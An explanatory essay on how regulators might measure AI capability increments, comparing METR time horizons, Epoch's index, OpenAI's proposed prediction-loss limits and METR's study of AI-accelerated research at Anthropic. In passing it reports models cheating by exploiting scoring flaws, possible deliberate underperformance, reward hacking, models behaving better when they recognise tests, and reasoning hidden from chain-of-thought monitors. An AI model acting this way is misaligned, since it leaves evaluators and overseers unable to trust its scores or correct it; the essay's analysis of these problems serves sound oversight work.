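Witkin's *Against the METR graph* calls the tasks contrived and the sample of human testers small and biased. METR concedes part of this. It rated its original longer tasks for messiness on a 16-point scale. They averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score 9 to 15. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks models can manage in real research are much shorter than the charts suggest.

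These are strong objections to treating a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of a professional's work, but weaker ones to comparing two models on the same tasks, provided that progress on tidy tasks carries over to messy ones. Progress from reinforcement learning may not carry over, because the method works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can for most test tasks. Model B improved through reinforcement learning, so its five-point gain could overstate its improvement on other tasks.

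*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the updated set of tasks that METR published in November 2026. The set includes much longer tasks, and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They did much better on work that can be checked. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The longer tasks extend the range METR can measure, but they also replace the reference again.

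### Software, thinking time and cheating

A model takes a test through software, often called a scaffold or harness, that gives it the task and tools and controls what it can still see of its earlier work. When METR moved from its own software to another program and ran the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Much of this may have been chance, though METR found that o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly better with the old software.

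The gap can be far larger. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles called ARC-AGI-3, gave GPT-6 Astra two scores on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. The lower score is the fair one to compare with other models, but the higher score is better evidence of what a well-equipped user could do. Subtracting an older model's standard score from the higher one would attribute the gain from better software to the new training run.

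The amount of reasoning a model may do before it answers has a similar effect. In Epoch's data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with a budget of 32,000 tokens. That 4.4-point difference is nearly as large as the gap between A and B. The gains shrink as the budget grows. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 2.1 points from a budget of 16,000 tokens, another 0.8 when the budget doubled, and only 0.1 when it doubled again.

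Models also cheat, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR looks for cheating with keyword searches and other models, and several people review the suspicious attempts. METR then has to decide whether to count a cheating attempt as a failure, leave it out or accept the pass. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating. The highest figure is over 4.5 doublings above the lowest, which at five points per doubling is a bigger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch's index.

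Each treatment has some merit. A model that cheats has not shown whether it can do the task, and finding a flaw in the scoring program takes some skill. In an agreed measurement, the developer must not choose the treatment after seeing the results.

### What a protocol would have to freeze

Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* supports the general case for stricter measurement. It criticises AI benchmarks for lacking formal notions of validity, reliability and calibration, and points to psychology, which developed the statistical predecessor of Epoch's formula to separate a person's ability from a test's difficulty. A protocol for measuring increments would need more specific rules, and the disputes over Epoch's and METR's numbers suggest what those rules should cover.

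The reference model has to remain available, because nobody can test A alongside B if A's developer withdraws it. In January, METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because companies had withdrawn some of them and others needed different software. A's developer could be required to keep A running for testers while it serves as the reference.

The tests and their estimated difficulties should stay private and unchanged for a set period. Some evidence suggests that freezing difficulties is workable. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports an experiment that estimated the difficulty of individual questions from the results of 12 models, then repeated the estimate 12 times, leaving out a different model each time. The new difficulties had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals on every benchmark. But correlation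 is unaffected by a shift that changes every difficulty equally. If every difficulty rose by three points, the correlation would be perfect, but the models' scores would still change. The protocol therefore has to freeze the difficulty values themselves.

Every set of tests will eventually need replacing, because models will saturate it. Before retiring a set, testers could run it and its replacement on the same group of models, including the reference, and publish the increment on both. That would reveal any disagreement between the two sets, such as the difference of two doublings between METR's sets for GPT-4 and GPT-5, before a decision depends on it.

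Both models should use the same version of the test software. If the purpose is to find dangerous abilities, they should also be tested with the best available software. They also need the same budget for answering. A token budget is easy to fix but favours models that need few words, while a dollar budget buys more whenever prices fall. METR has tried building the budget into the measure with its "expenditure horizon", the amount of spending at which an AI system and people achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, in which six models could each spend up to $10,000 a run on speeding up the training of a small language model. Their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, but one task is far too little for a general reference.

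Elicitation, getting a model to perform at its best, is harder to standardise. METR tries out software and fixes spurious failures on a small practice set before it runs the real test, and the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. A protocol could give both models the same number of staff days. This would be fair to the developers but could understate the capability of a new model that testers don't yet know how to use. It also wouldn't reveal whether a model had underperformed on purpose.

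Finally, the protocol has to name the statistical method and the date of the estimate. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had made recent models' curves too shallow and so exaggerated their 50% horizons. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20%. A regulator could apply such corrections only to future decisions. It should also ask for a confidence interval on the increment. METR calculates an interval for each model separately, but two models tested on the same tasks share many errors, such as a wrong estimate of how long a task takes a human, so the difference between their scores may be more certain than either score.

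### Model B's five points

Suppose B's developer tested A without extended reasoning and B with it. If extended reasoning adds 4.4 points, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.5, it accounts for all but 0.6 of B's five-point gain. If the developer instead tested A with extended reasoning and B without it, the true gain is 9.4 points, or almost two doublings. A change of edition could move the result by another point or two in either direction.

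Retesting A next to B under the same conditions would take perhaps two weeks' work and remove most of this error, but not the error from having a limited number of tasks. A rule that applied at exactly five points would therefore treat B almost at random, so the regulator would have to decide in advance whether an uncertain result counts as exceeding the limit. An increment whose interval merely includes five points might be enough to require a retest, since a false alarm would place little burden on the developer. An order to stop training should probably require the whole interval to lie above the limit.

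## Measuring the change with prediction loss

Developers and testers have to replace capability tests every few years, and each replacement changes the reference. A fixed piece of text lasts longer, because testers can score almost any language model, old or new, on how well it predicts the next token. In November 2026 OpenAI published such scores for its models back to GPT-3.5 and proposed common limits based partly on them. Since then, most of the dispute has been about gains from reinforcement learning, which these scores don't measure.

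### Log-perplexity

Log-perplexity is another name for the loss L in the scaling law. For a held-out text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, p₂ is the probability it gave to the actual second token after seeing the first, and so on. If a text has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39)/2 = 1.04. The perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.8, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

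Confident mistakes raise log-perplexity sharply. Assigning probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 to two correct tokens gives a log-perplexity of 2.31, while assigning 0.5 to both gives 0.69, although the average probability is the same.

A developer can measure log-perplexity before post-training because the measurement doesn't require the model to follow instructions, use tools or reason before it answers. Microsoft pre-trained its model MAI-Base-2 for 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia processors in August and September 2026. According to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), post-training was still under way on 15 October, when Microsoft announced that the model had beaten open-weight competitors on internal tests of code, science and mathematics. A regulator could get a loss figure just as early, before anyone had used the finished model. The developer can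 also track the loss during pre-training and stop the run if it approaches a limit.

Prediction loss keeps falling as models improve, even after benchmarks saturate, because ordinary text contains predictions of every difficulty, from a closing bracket to the next step in an argument. A model that raises the probability of a correct but hard-to-predict token from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers its loss, even if its result on a pass-or-fail test stays the same.

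### OpenAI's figures and the proposed limits

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his proposal on 22 November 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. OpenAI had measured the models on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it kept out of training, according to the Hindustan Times. Pachocki chose this snapshot because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its progress in pre-training.

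The table's third column converts each value into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Model | Typical probability | Abilities that Pachocki links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Recent models | Over 45% | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
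| About 0.76 | A model he does not name | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | Future models | 50–51% | Unknown |

Pachocki wants an industry standard that sets a first limit on development and specifies what developers must achieve before they cross it. Further limits would follow. His example of a requirement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Business Standard reported that he did not say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect.

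Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68–0.70 window, and how to challenge the safety arguments for them, before anyone uses one, but he does not propose the window as a limit. Because new abilities appeared at earlier levels, he expects more to appear there, and he admits that OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

He worries most that AI systems will soon do research on pre-training itself. He thinks this could lead to an "avalanche" of advances as early as 2027 and doubts that work on monitoring and alignment would keep up. A limit on loss would apply whether people or AI systems found the improvement.

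Prediction loss would also work as a measure however little compute the improvement took. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run, and many took far less. According to 机器之心, these included models that advanced the frontier. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss such a run, but if the pre-trained model was better, the loss would still show it.

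The link between loss and particular abilities is weaker than the table might suggest, because Pachocki matched the abilities to the loss values afterwards. He acknowledges that nobody could tell in advance at what loss they would appear. Mowshowitz accepts his account of the mathematics results but asks how much of the correlation exists just because everything improves over time. A large fall in loss is therefore a good reason to look for new abilities, but it does little to show which ones to look for.

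### Comparing one company with another

Microsoft was the first to publish a comparable figure. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, reported that Microsoft's base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's held-out code, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The comparison was possible because OpenAI let Microsoft use the data and both companies use the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Few competitors could make the same comparison. Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI and has a licence to its technology until 2032.

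Companies with different tokenizers cannot compare log-perplexity directly, because a longer token contains more to predict. Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte instead. A byte is a unit of stored text, roughly one character of English or code, and the number of bytes in a file does not depend on the tokenizer. The conversion is

bits per byte = log-perplexity / (0.693 × average bytes per token)

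where 0.693 is ln 2, which converts natural logarithms into bits. Suppose one company's tokens average 4 bytes and its model has a log-perplexity of 0.80. That is 0.80/(0.693 × 4), or 0.289 bits per byte. Another company's tokens average 5 bytes, and its model has a log-perplexity of 1.00. That is also 0.289 bits per byte, so the two models predict the text equally well, although the second looks 25% worse per token.

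The same problem may affect OpenAI's own curve. GPT-4o used a newer tokenizer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures do not correct for the change. If the newer tokens contained 5% more code on average, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. The curve would then understate the progress between GPT-4 and later models. But a single change of tokenizer could not explain why the loss fell so steeply in 2026, two years after GPT-4o.

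Bits per byte is practical, and Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* already uses it to compare base models on held-out code, question answering, science and mathematics. But the result still depends on the text used. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) warns against assuming that perplexity on one kind of text carries over to others, and provides a benchmark that measures many kinds separately. If OpenAI trains its models on other parts of its codebase, for instance, those models would have an advantage on the held-out part, and 0.819 would understate how good Microsoft's model is.

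Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December, covering models from the first Claude model of 2023 to three unreleased models of August, September and November 2026. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Anthropic used its own data and units, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Google does not appear to have published a curve by early December. Comparing all the companies would require a text that no developer owns or has seen, and someone outside the companies to run the comparison.

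### Gains that leave the loss unchanged

Anthropic released its curve with an argument against relying on it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pre-training, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. His main objection is that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its pre-training loss.

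He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's capability index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures:

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss, but their index scores were 130, 133 and 140.

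Prediction loss can change little for years while models improve. On OpenAI's graph, Mowshowitz sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. A regulator who tracked only loss during those years would have seen little sign of that progress. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

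In the invented case, Model B gains five points on the capability index but would show no increment when measured by prediction loss, because its pre-trained model is A.

Pachocki lists this weakness himself. OpenAI argues that post-training mainly draws out latent abilities. If so, the loss would still indicate what a model might eventually be able to do, and much of what o3 could do would already have been present in a model like GPT-4o. OpenAI may be right, but GPT-4's score of 0.91 did not show in 2023 how much developers would later get out of models with nearly the same loss. A regulator also needs to know when a dangerous ability becomes usable, which depends on post-training.

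The objection rules out a limit based on loss alone. But Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and Kaplan would also combine several measures, including capability tests after post-training.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pre-training might lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed tasks can teach a model to raise its score in ways nobody intended. He points to Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, in which models with larger pre-trained bases did better. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67, with lower scores being better. Kaplan adds that this trend is harder to interpret because models have become better at recognising tests, and a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

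Kaplan partly agrees with Pachocki about monitoring. He accepts that a stronger pre-trained model can do more reasoning internally, where a chain-of-thought monitor cannot read it. This is probably the best reason to track loss separately from test scores, because two models with the same index score could differ in how much reasoning they can do unobserved. The model with the lower loss would be the more worrying one.

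### Confidence and accuracy

PYMNTS reported a warning from Google DeepMind researchers that low perplexity does not prove accuracy. The warning seems to come from *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026), a January preprint that predates Pachocki's proposal by ten months. Its central point is that perplexity combines how often a model is right with how confident it is.

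They illustrate this with a model that chooses between two answers and always has the same confidence c in its choice. If it is right a fraction a of the time,

log-perplexity = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

A model that is right 80% of the time with 80% confidence has a prediction loss of 0.50. A model that is right 85% of the time with 99% confidence makes fewer mistakes but has a worse loss, 0.70. At 99% confidence, it would have to be right about 89% of the time to match the first model.

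Averaging over long texts can also hide a mistake. Veličković and colleagues proved that if a language model of a common type can copy some endless sequence with complete confidence, however much of it the model receives, it must also copy some similar sequences wrongly with a log-perplexity close to zero. If the model has to copy 999 zeros followed by a one but writes a thousand zeros, the mistake adds only 0.007 to the average, even if the model gave the final one a probability of 0.001.

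In another experiment, they trained a small model to tell whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones, and tested many checkpoints from the training run. On strings of the lengths it had trained on, lower log-perplexity went with better results (a correlation of −0.94). On much longer strings the correlation was +0.31, so checkpoints with lower log-perplexity had a slight tendency to do worse.

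These results do not refute Pachocki's claim that large falls in loss on realistic text have come with new abilities, because the experiments used artificial tasks and were about which of several models to choose. The results are more relevant to small differences in loss, such as whether a model at 0.77 is really better than one at 0.78, and to tasks unlike anything in the training data.

### The choice of held-out text

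The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports Ord's concern, thinks this is unlikely but possible, and adds that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

Random error is unlikely to explain the whole curve. If the loss on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 1.5, the mean over 10,000 independent tokens would have a standard error of 0.015, a tenth of the fall from 0.91 to 0.76. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the true error would be larger. But every model predicts the same text, and a difficult passage tends to raise all their losses together, so the differences between models are more reliable than the individual losses.

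A systematic error is harder to rule out. Newer models may have trained on more code that resembles the snapshot, or on leaked copies of parts of it. Their loss would then fall faster on this text than on others. An artifact peculiar to OpenAI's code is less likely because the loss of Anthropic's models also fell on Anthropic's own data, with a large drop for its unreleased November model. OpenAI could test for a systematic error directly by scoring all its models on several other texts, including some written after the newest model's training ended.

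Developers normally want the lowest loss they can get, but a developer close to a binding limit would want its loss to look higher. Kaplan warns that loss would become easier to manipulate once it was a target. A developer could leave certain kinds of code out of pre-training and add them later, or stop pre-training just above the limit and continue much the same training but call it post-training.

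A developer could also raise the loss by changing the model's confidence. In the two-answer example, raising the confidence of the model that is right 80% of the time from 80% to 95% increases its log-perplexity from 0.50 to 0.64 without changing its answers. An auditor could correct for this by adjusting the confidence to whatever level gives the lowest loss, and could keep the test text secret so that developers could not avoid training on similar material. Training that a developer moves to a later stage is harder to detect, because the auditor would have to measure the loss again after that stage, when reinforcement learning may have raised it for other reasons.

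### The unknown floor

Pachocki expects progress to look slower as a model's loss approaches E, the floor in the scaling law, even though each small reduction in loss will represent a larger gain in intelligence. Nobody knows the value of E, so we can't tell how large a gain a given reduction represents.

The table shows a fall in loss from 0.80 under two assumed floors. The scaling law converts this fall into a multiple of training compute, with illustrative exponents of 0.05 and 0.10 chosen to give both curves the same slope at 0.80.

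| | Floor of 0.50 | Floor of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining gap at 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Share of the gap closed at 0.76 | 13% | 27% |
| Equivalent increase in compute at 0.76 | 17-fold | 22-fold |
| Share of the gap closed at 0.69 | 37% | 73% |
| Equivalent increase in compute at 0.69 | 9,300-fold | 550,000-fold |

If the floor is 0.65, the same fall of 0.04 closes twice as much of the remaining gap. The two compute equivalents are still close at that point, but they differ by a factor of about 60 by the middle of Pachocki's window. If the floor were above 0.70, no amount of compute would let a model genuinely reach the window.

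The floor also depends on the text and the tokenizer. Two companies could measure the same fall of 0.04 on different texts and have made quite different amounts of progress. Converting the figures to bits per byte would not reveal the difference.

A regulator can enforce a fixed limit on the loss, such as 0.72 on a particular text, without knowing the floor. A rule that allowed the loss to fall by, say, 0.02 a year would be harder to justify. If the floor were 0.65, a fall of 0.02 would close 13% of the remaining gap for a model at 0.80 and 40% for a model at 0.70, so the rule would permit larger advances as models improved.

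## Comparing the rate of progress with a past trend

Model B came out four months after Model A and scored five points higher on the capability index, a rate of 15 points a year. If earlier models also gained 15 points a year, B is on trend, but if they gained 7.5, the rate of progress has doubled. A regulator who wants to know whether development is accelerating therefore needs a past rate of progress as the reference.

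### A ratio of two slopes

The usual method is to plot each model's score against its date, then fit one straight line to the older models and another to the recent ones:

score = s + b × t

Here t is the time in years, s is the score at the start, and the slope b is the gain in points per year. The acceleration ratio is

R = b_recent / b_reference

If R is 2, one year now brings as much progress as two years did before.

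R doesn't depend on the zero or the unit of the index. If Epoch AI made every point on its index half as large, both slopes would double and R would stay the same. But a point must represent the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. If five points near the top represented a smaller improvement than five points lower down, R would exaggerate the acceleration.

Effective compute and METR's time horizon grow exponentially, so the trend lines have to be fitted to their logarithms. Doubling the rate then means squaring the yearly multiple. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms each contribute a factor of three, so effective compute normally grows ninefold a year. Twice that rate is 81-fold growth a year.

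A slope based on two models is very uncertain. A new edition of the index can move a score by two points, so B's gain could be anywhere from three to seven points, and its rate from 9 to 21 points a year. Waiting for more models reduces the error but delays the answer. If progress suddenly doubled from 7 to 14 points a year, the new trend would be less than two points above the old one after three months, and few tests could detect that difference.

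The analyst also has to choose where the old period ends. An analyst who looks at the chart first and picks the point where the line seems to bend may only be fitting noise. Epoch AI used a stricter method. It fitted several curves to each of four capability measures, including a straight line and a hyperbola, which gets steeper over time, and compared how well they predicted scores left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, apparently caused by reasoning models.

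A single jump can look like a lasting change of speed. Suppose models gain 7 points a year throughout, apart from a one-time jump of 4 points halfway through the last year. A line fitted to evenly spaced scores from that year has a slope of 13 points a year, so R is almost 1.9. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, offered explanations of this kind when Claude Mythos Preview seemed ahead of trend in coding. The result might have been a fluke, Anthropic might have caught up after lagging behind, or it might have increased training compute by an unusually large amount that it could not keep repeating. Only scores from later models can show whether the steeper slope lasts.

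### The thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both have safety thresholds that depend on the speed of progress. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy set the threshold at two years of progress in a single year, measured against the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year in that period, the product of 4.2 for training compute, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for post-training. Two years of growth at that rate would be 35², or 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

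The factor of 3 for post-training was an informal estimate. A factor of 2 would have made the threshold about 550-fold, and a factor of 4 about 2,200-fold. Even the rounding matters when a company is close to the threshold, because growth of 35-fold a year produces a 1,000-fold increase in only 1.94 years.

The Anthropic policy of July 2026 no longer gives a number for effective compute. The company can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has these conditions:

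- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the reference rate. There are two reference rates, and progress has to be twice as fast as both. One is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI to AI research. The other is the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three model generations.
- Automation of research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
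- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Using the fastest past period as the reference makes false alarms less likely, since ordinary variation makes some periods look faster than average, but it also makes a real acceleration harder to recognise. Excluding periods with a lot of help from AI is sensible, because otherwise the acceleration that Anthropic wants to detect would gradually become part of the reference.

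OpenAI's threshold is much higher. Under its 2025 framework, self-improvement reaches the critical level when a generational improvement takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. If normal growth is ninefold a year, this fivefold speed-up would mean growth of about 59,000-fold in a year, compared with 81-fold if the pace doubled.

"Generational" is also open to interpretation. In Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, the step from GPT-4o to o1 was more than twice as large as the step from o1 to o3, yet either could count as a generation.

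### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November 2026, examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for evaluations, but that AI companies give it access and free tokens.

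Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it received from Anthropic, which included test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, surveys, code output and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to the company's internal systems and unreleased models.

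METR measured progress on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic can use it to score models that nobody outside the company has seen, but outsiders can't repeat the tests, and they can disagree about the scores Anthropic publishes. Todd reported that outsiders thought Mythos Preview was on trend on Epoch's index, while on Anthropic's version it looked like six months of progress in about two. A reader replied that both claims used the same data points from Anthropic.

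On AECI, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also drew on evidence it could not publish, and judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

| Estimate | Acceleration ratio |
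|---|---|
| Anthropic's report on Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate on AECI | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's main estimate was higher than the earlier 1.7 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of them by codename. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the released models could argue for a single jump at Mythos, with no change of pace before or after it. The unreleased models make that explanation much less convincing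 because they continue the steeper line.

Adding unreleased models can also distort a comparison. If the older period includes only models good enough to release, while the recent period includes every model, the two trend lines cover different groups. Dates can cause a similar error. If the trend rises 14 points a year, dating a model by the end of its training instead of by its release two months later raises it 2.3 points relative to the trend. A regulator should therefore ask for every model's score and the date its training ended, for both periods.

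### A slow past or a fast present

The ratio R depends as much on the old slope as on the new one. METR warned that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a more typical slope would have been 25% steeper, R falls from 1.9 to about 1.5 (1.9/1.25) with no change in the recent scores, and its interval moves from 1.5–2.8 to 1.2–2.2.

Adding other developers has a similar effect. Given METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers' models, Bot Mutiny suggests two possibilities. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, making its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to the benchmarks than other companies' models.

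A regulator who has agreed a pace with each company would compare Anthropic with its own past, even if Anthropic was only catching up with other developers. The all-developer figure is better if the agreement covers the frontier as a whole. Anthropic's threshold refers to the rate of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities", and it is unclear whether this means its own models or everyone's. The earlier version of the threshold was clearer because it referred to the world's most capable model.

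Accounts of METR's study differ on the reference period. METR's overall judgement uses March 2024 to October 2025. NDTV quotes a comparison with the two years from October 2023, while *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the reference as the twelve months before October 2025. R would differ if progress differed between those three periods. An agreement on pace would have to specify the dates, the models and the slope itself, since a later edition of the index could change the old scores.

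METR also gave reasons why its figure might be too low. Some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index had sometimes understated the growth of real-world effects, according to a German translation of METR's opening pages in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. But the figure might also be too high, because AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress on other work may have accelerated less.

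### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. An estimate like this is called attribution. It requires a comparison between what happened and what would have happened if Anthropic's researchers had worked without AI, and nobody can observe that second world. If R₀ is the acceleration ratio there, then

share due to AI = (R − R₀) / (R − 1)

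Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9 times that rate. AI accounts for 80% of the increase, or 0.72, and other causes for the remaining 0.18. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.18 times the old rate. With AI but no other new causes, it would have been 1.72 times the old rate, assuming that the effects add up.

Whether this meets a threshold of 2 depends on which ratio the threshold refers to.

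| Ratio | METR's central estimate | R needed to reach 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Current pace compared with the old pace | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| Pace with only AI's contribution added, compared with the old pace | 1.72 | 2.25 |
| Current pace compared with today's pace without AI | 1.61 | 2.67 |

All three central estimates are below 2, but METR's interval for R runs up to 2.8, so progress does not clearly fail any of the three tests. Anthropic's policy does not require AI to account for the whole doubling, so 1.72 is not necessarily decisive. But one of the policy's references is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. If that means today's rate in a world without AI, the last row applies, and progress would have to be nearly 2.7 times as fast as before.

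#### Ruling out other causes

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic did use more compute, but the old trend already included steady exponential growth in compute. Compute could therefore explain the acceleration only if it had grown faster than before.

Other causes are harder to rule out. METR thought they had probably played a large part in late 2025. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez argues that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but cannot account for how long it has lasted. That is reasonable for a single breakthrough, which would cause a jump and then a return to the old slope. It is less persuasive for hiring, because a company that keeps hiring faster could keep improving faster.

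Hyperdimensional, a newsletter whose author works at OpenAI, objects instead that METR's finding covers only training compute, while Anthropic also uses a lot of compute to run Claude for programming, designing experiments and generating synthetic data. Every leading developer has greatly increased this use since METR's reference period. The newsletter also mentions sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, speaking for themselves, who criticised a lack of empirical rigour or pointed out that spending on compute is growing even faster than capability.

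The objection points to a problem with attributing any percentage of the acceleration to AI. Suppose part of the acceleration requires both a capable model and enough chips to run thousands of copies of it. Without either, that part would disappear, so an analyst could attribute all of it to AI or all of it to compute. More data would not settle which is right, so a rule on AI-driven acceleration would have to specify how to count the two causes. Anthropic's policy lists increased compute among the other factors but does not address compute used to automate research.

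#### Working up from the researchers

One can also estimate how much AI helps individual researchers and calculate the effect on the whole company. Cotra instead starts from a doubled pace and asks how much faster the researchers must be working.

Suppose growth in training compute and better algorithms each contribute one unit of progress a year. For the total to double from two units to four while compute still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress would have to speed up by roughly 2.5 to 3 times, and widens this range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share are uncertain.

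Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model they matter equally, and progress is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). For progress to be 2 to 3 times faster with the same growth in experiment compute, labour has to increase 4 to 9 times. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, so sustaining the faster pace takes a larger increase, perhaps ten times. By this she means that each existing researcher would have to think, read and type ten times faster, not that there would be ten times as many employees.

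Her estimate is close to what Anthropic's staff reported. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the sample size, wording and framing of the report's survey, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its case.

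Cotra's first two steps, run forward, give a result that depends heavily on the answers. A 12-fold gain in labour would make algorithmic progress √12, or about 3.5, times as fast, and total progress (1 + 3.5)/2, or about 2.2, times as fast. If the true gain was threefold, total progress would be only about 1.4 times as fast, even before allowing for improvements becoming harder to find.

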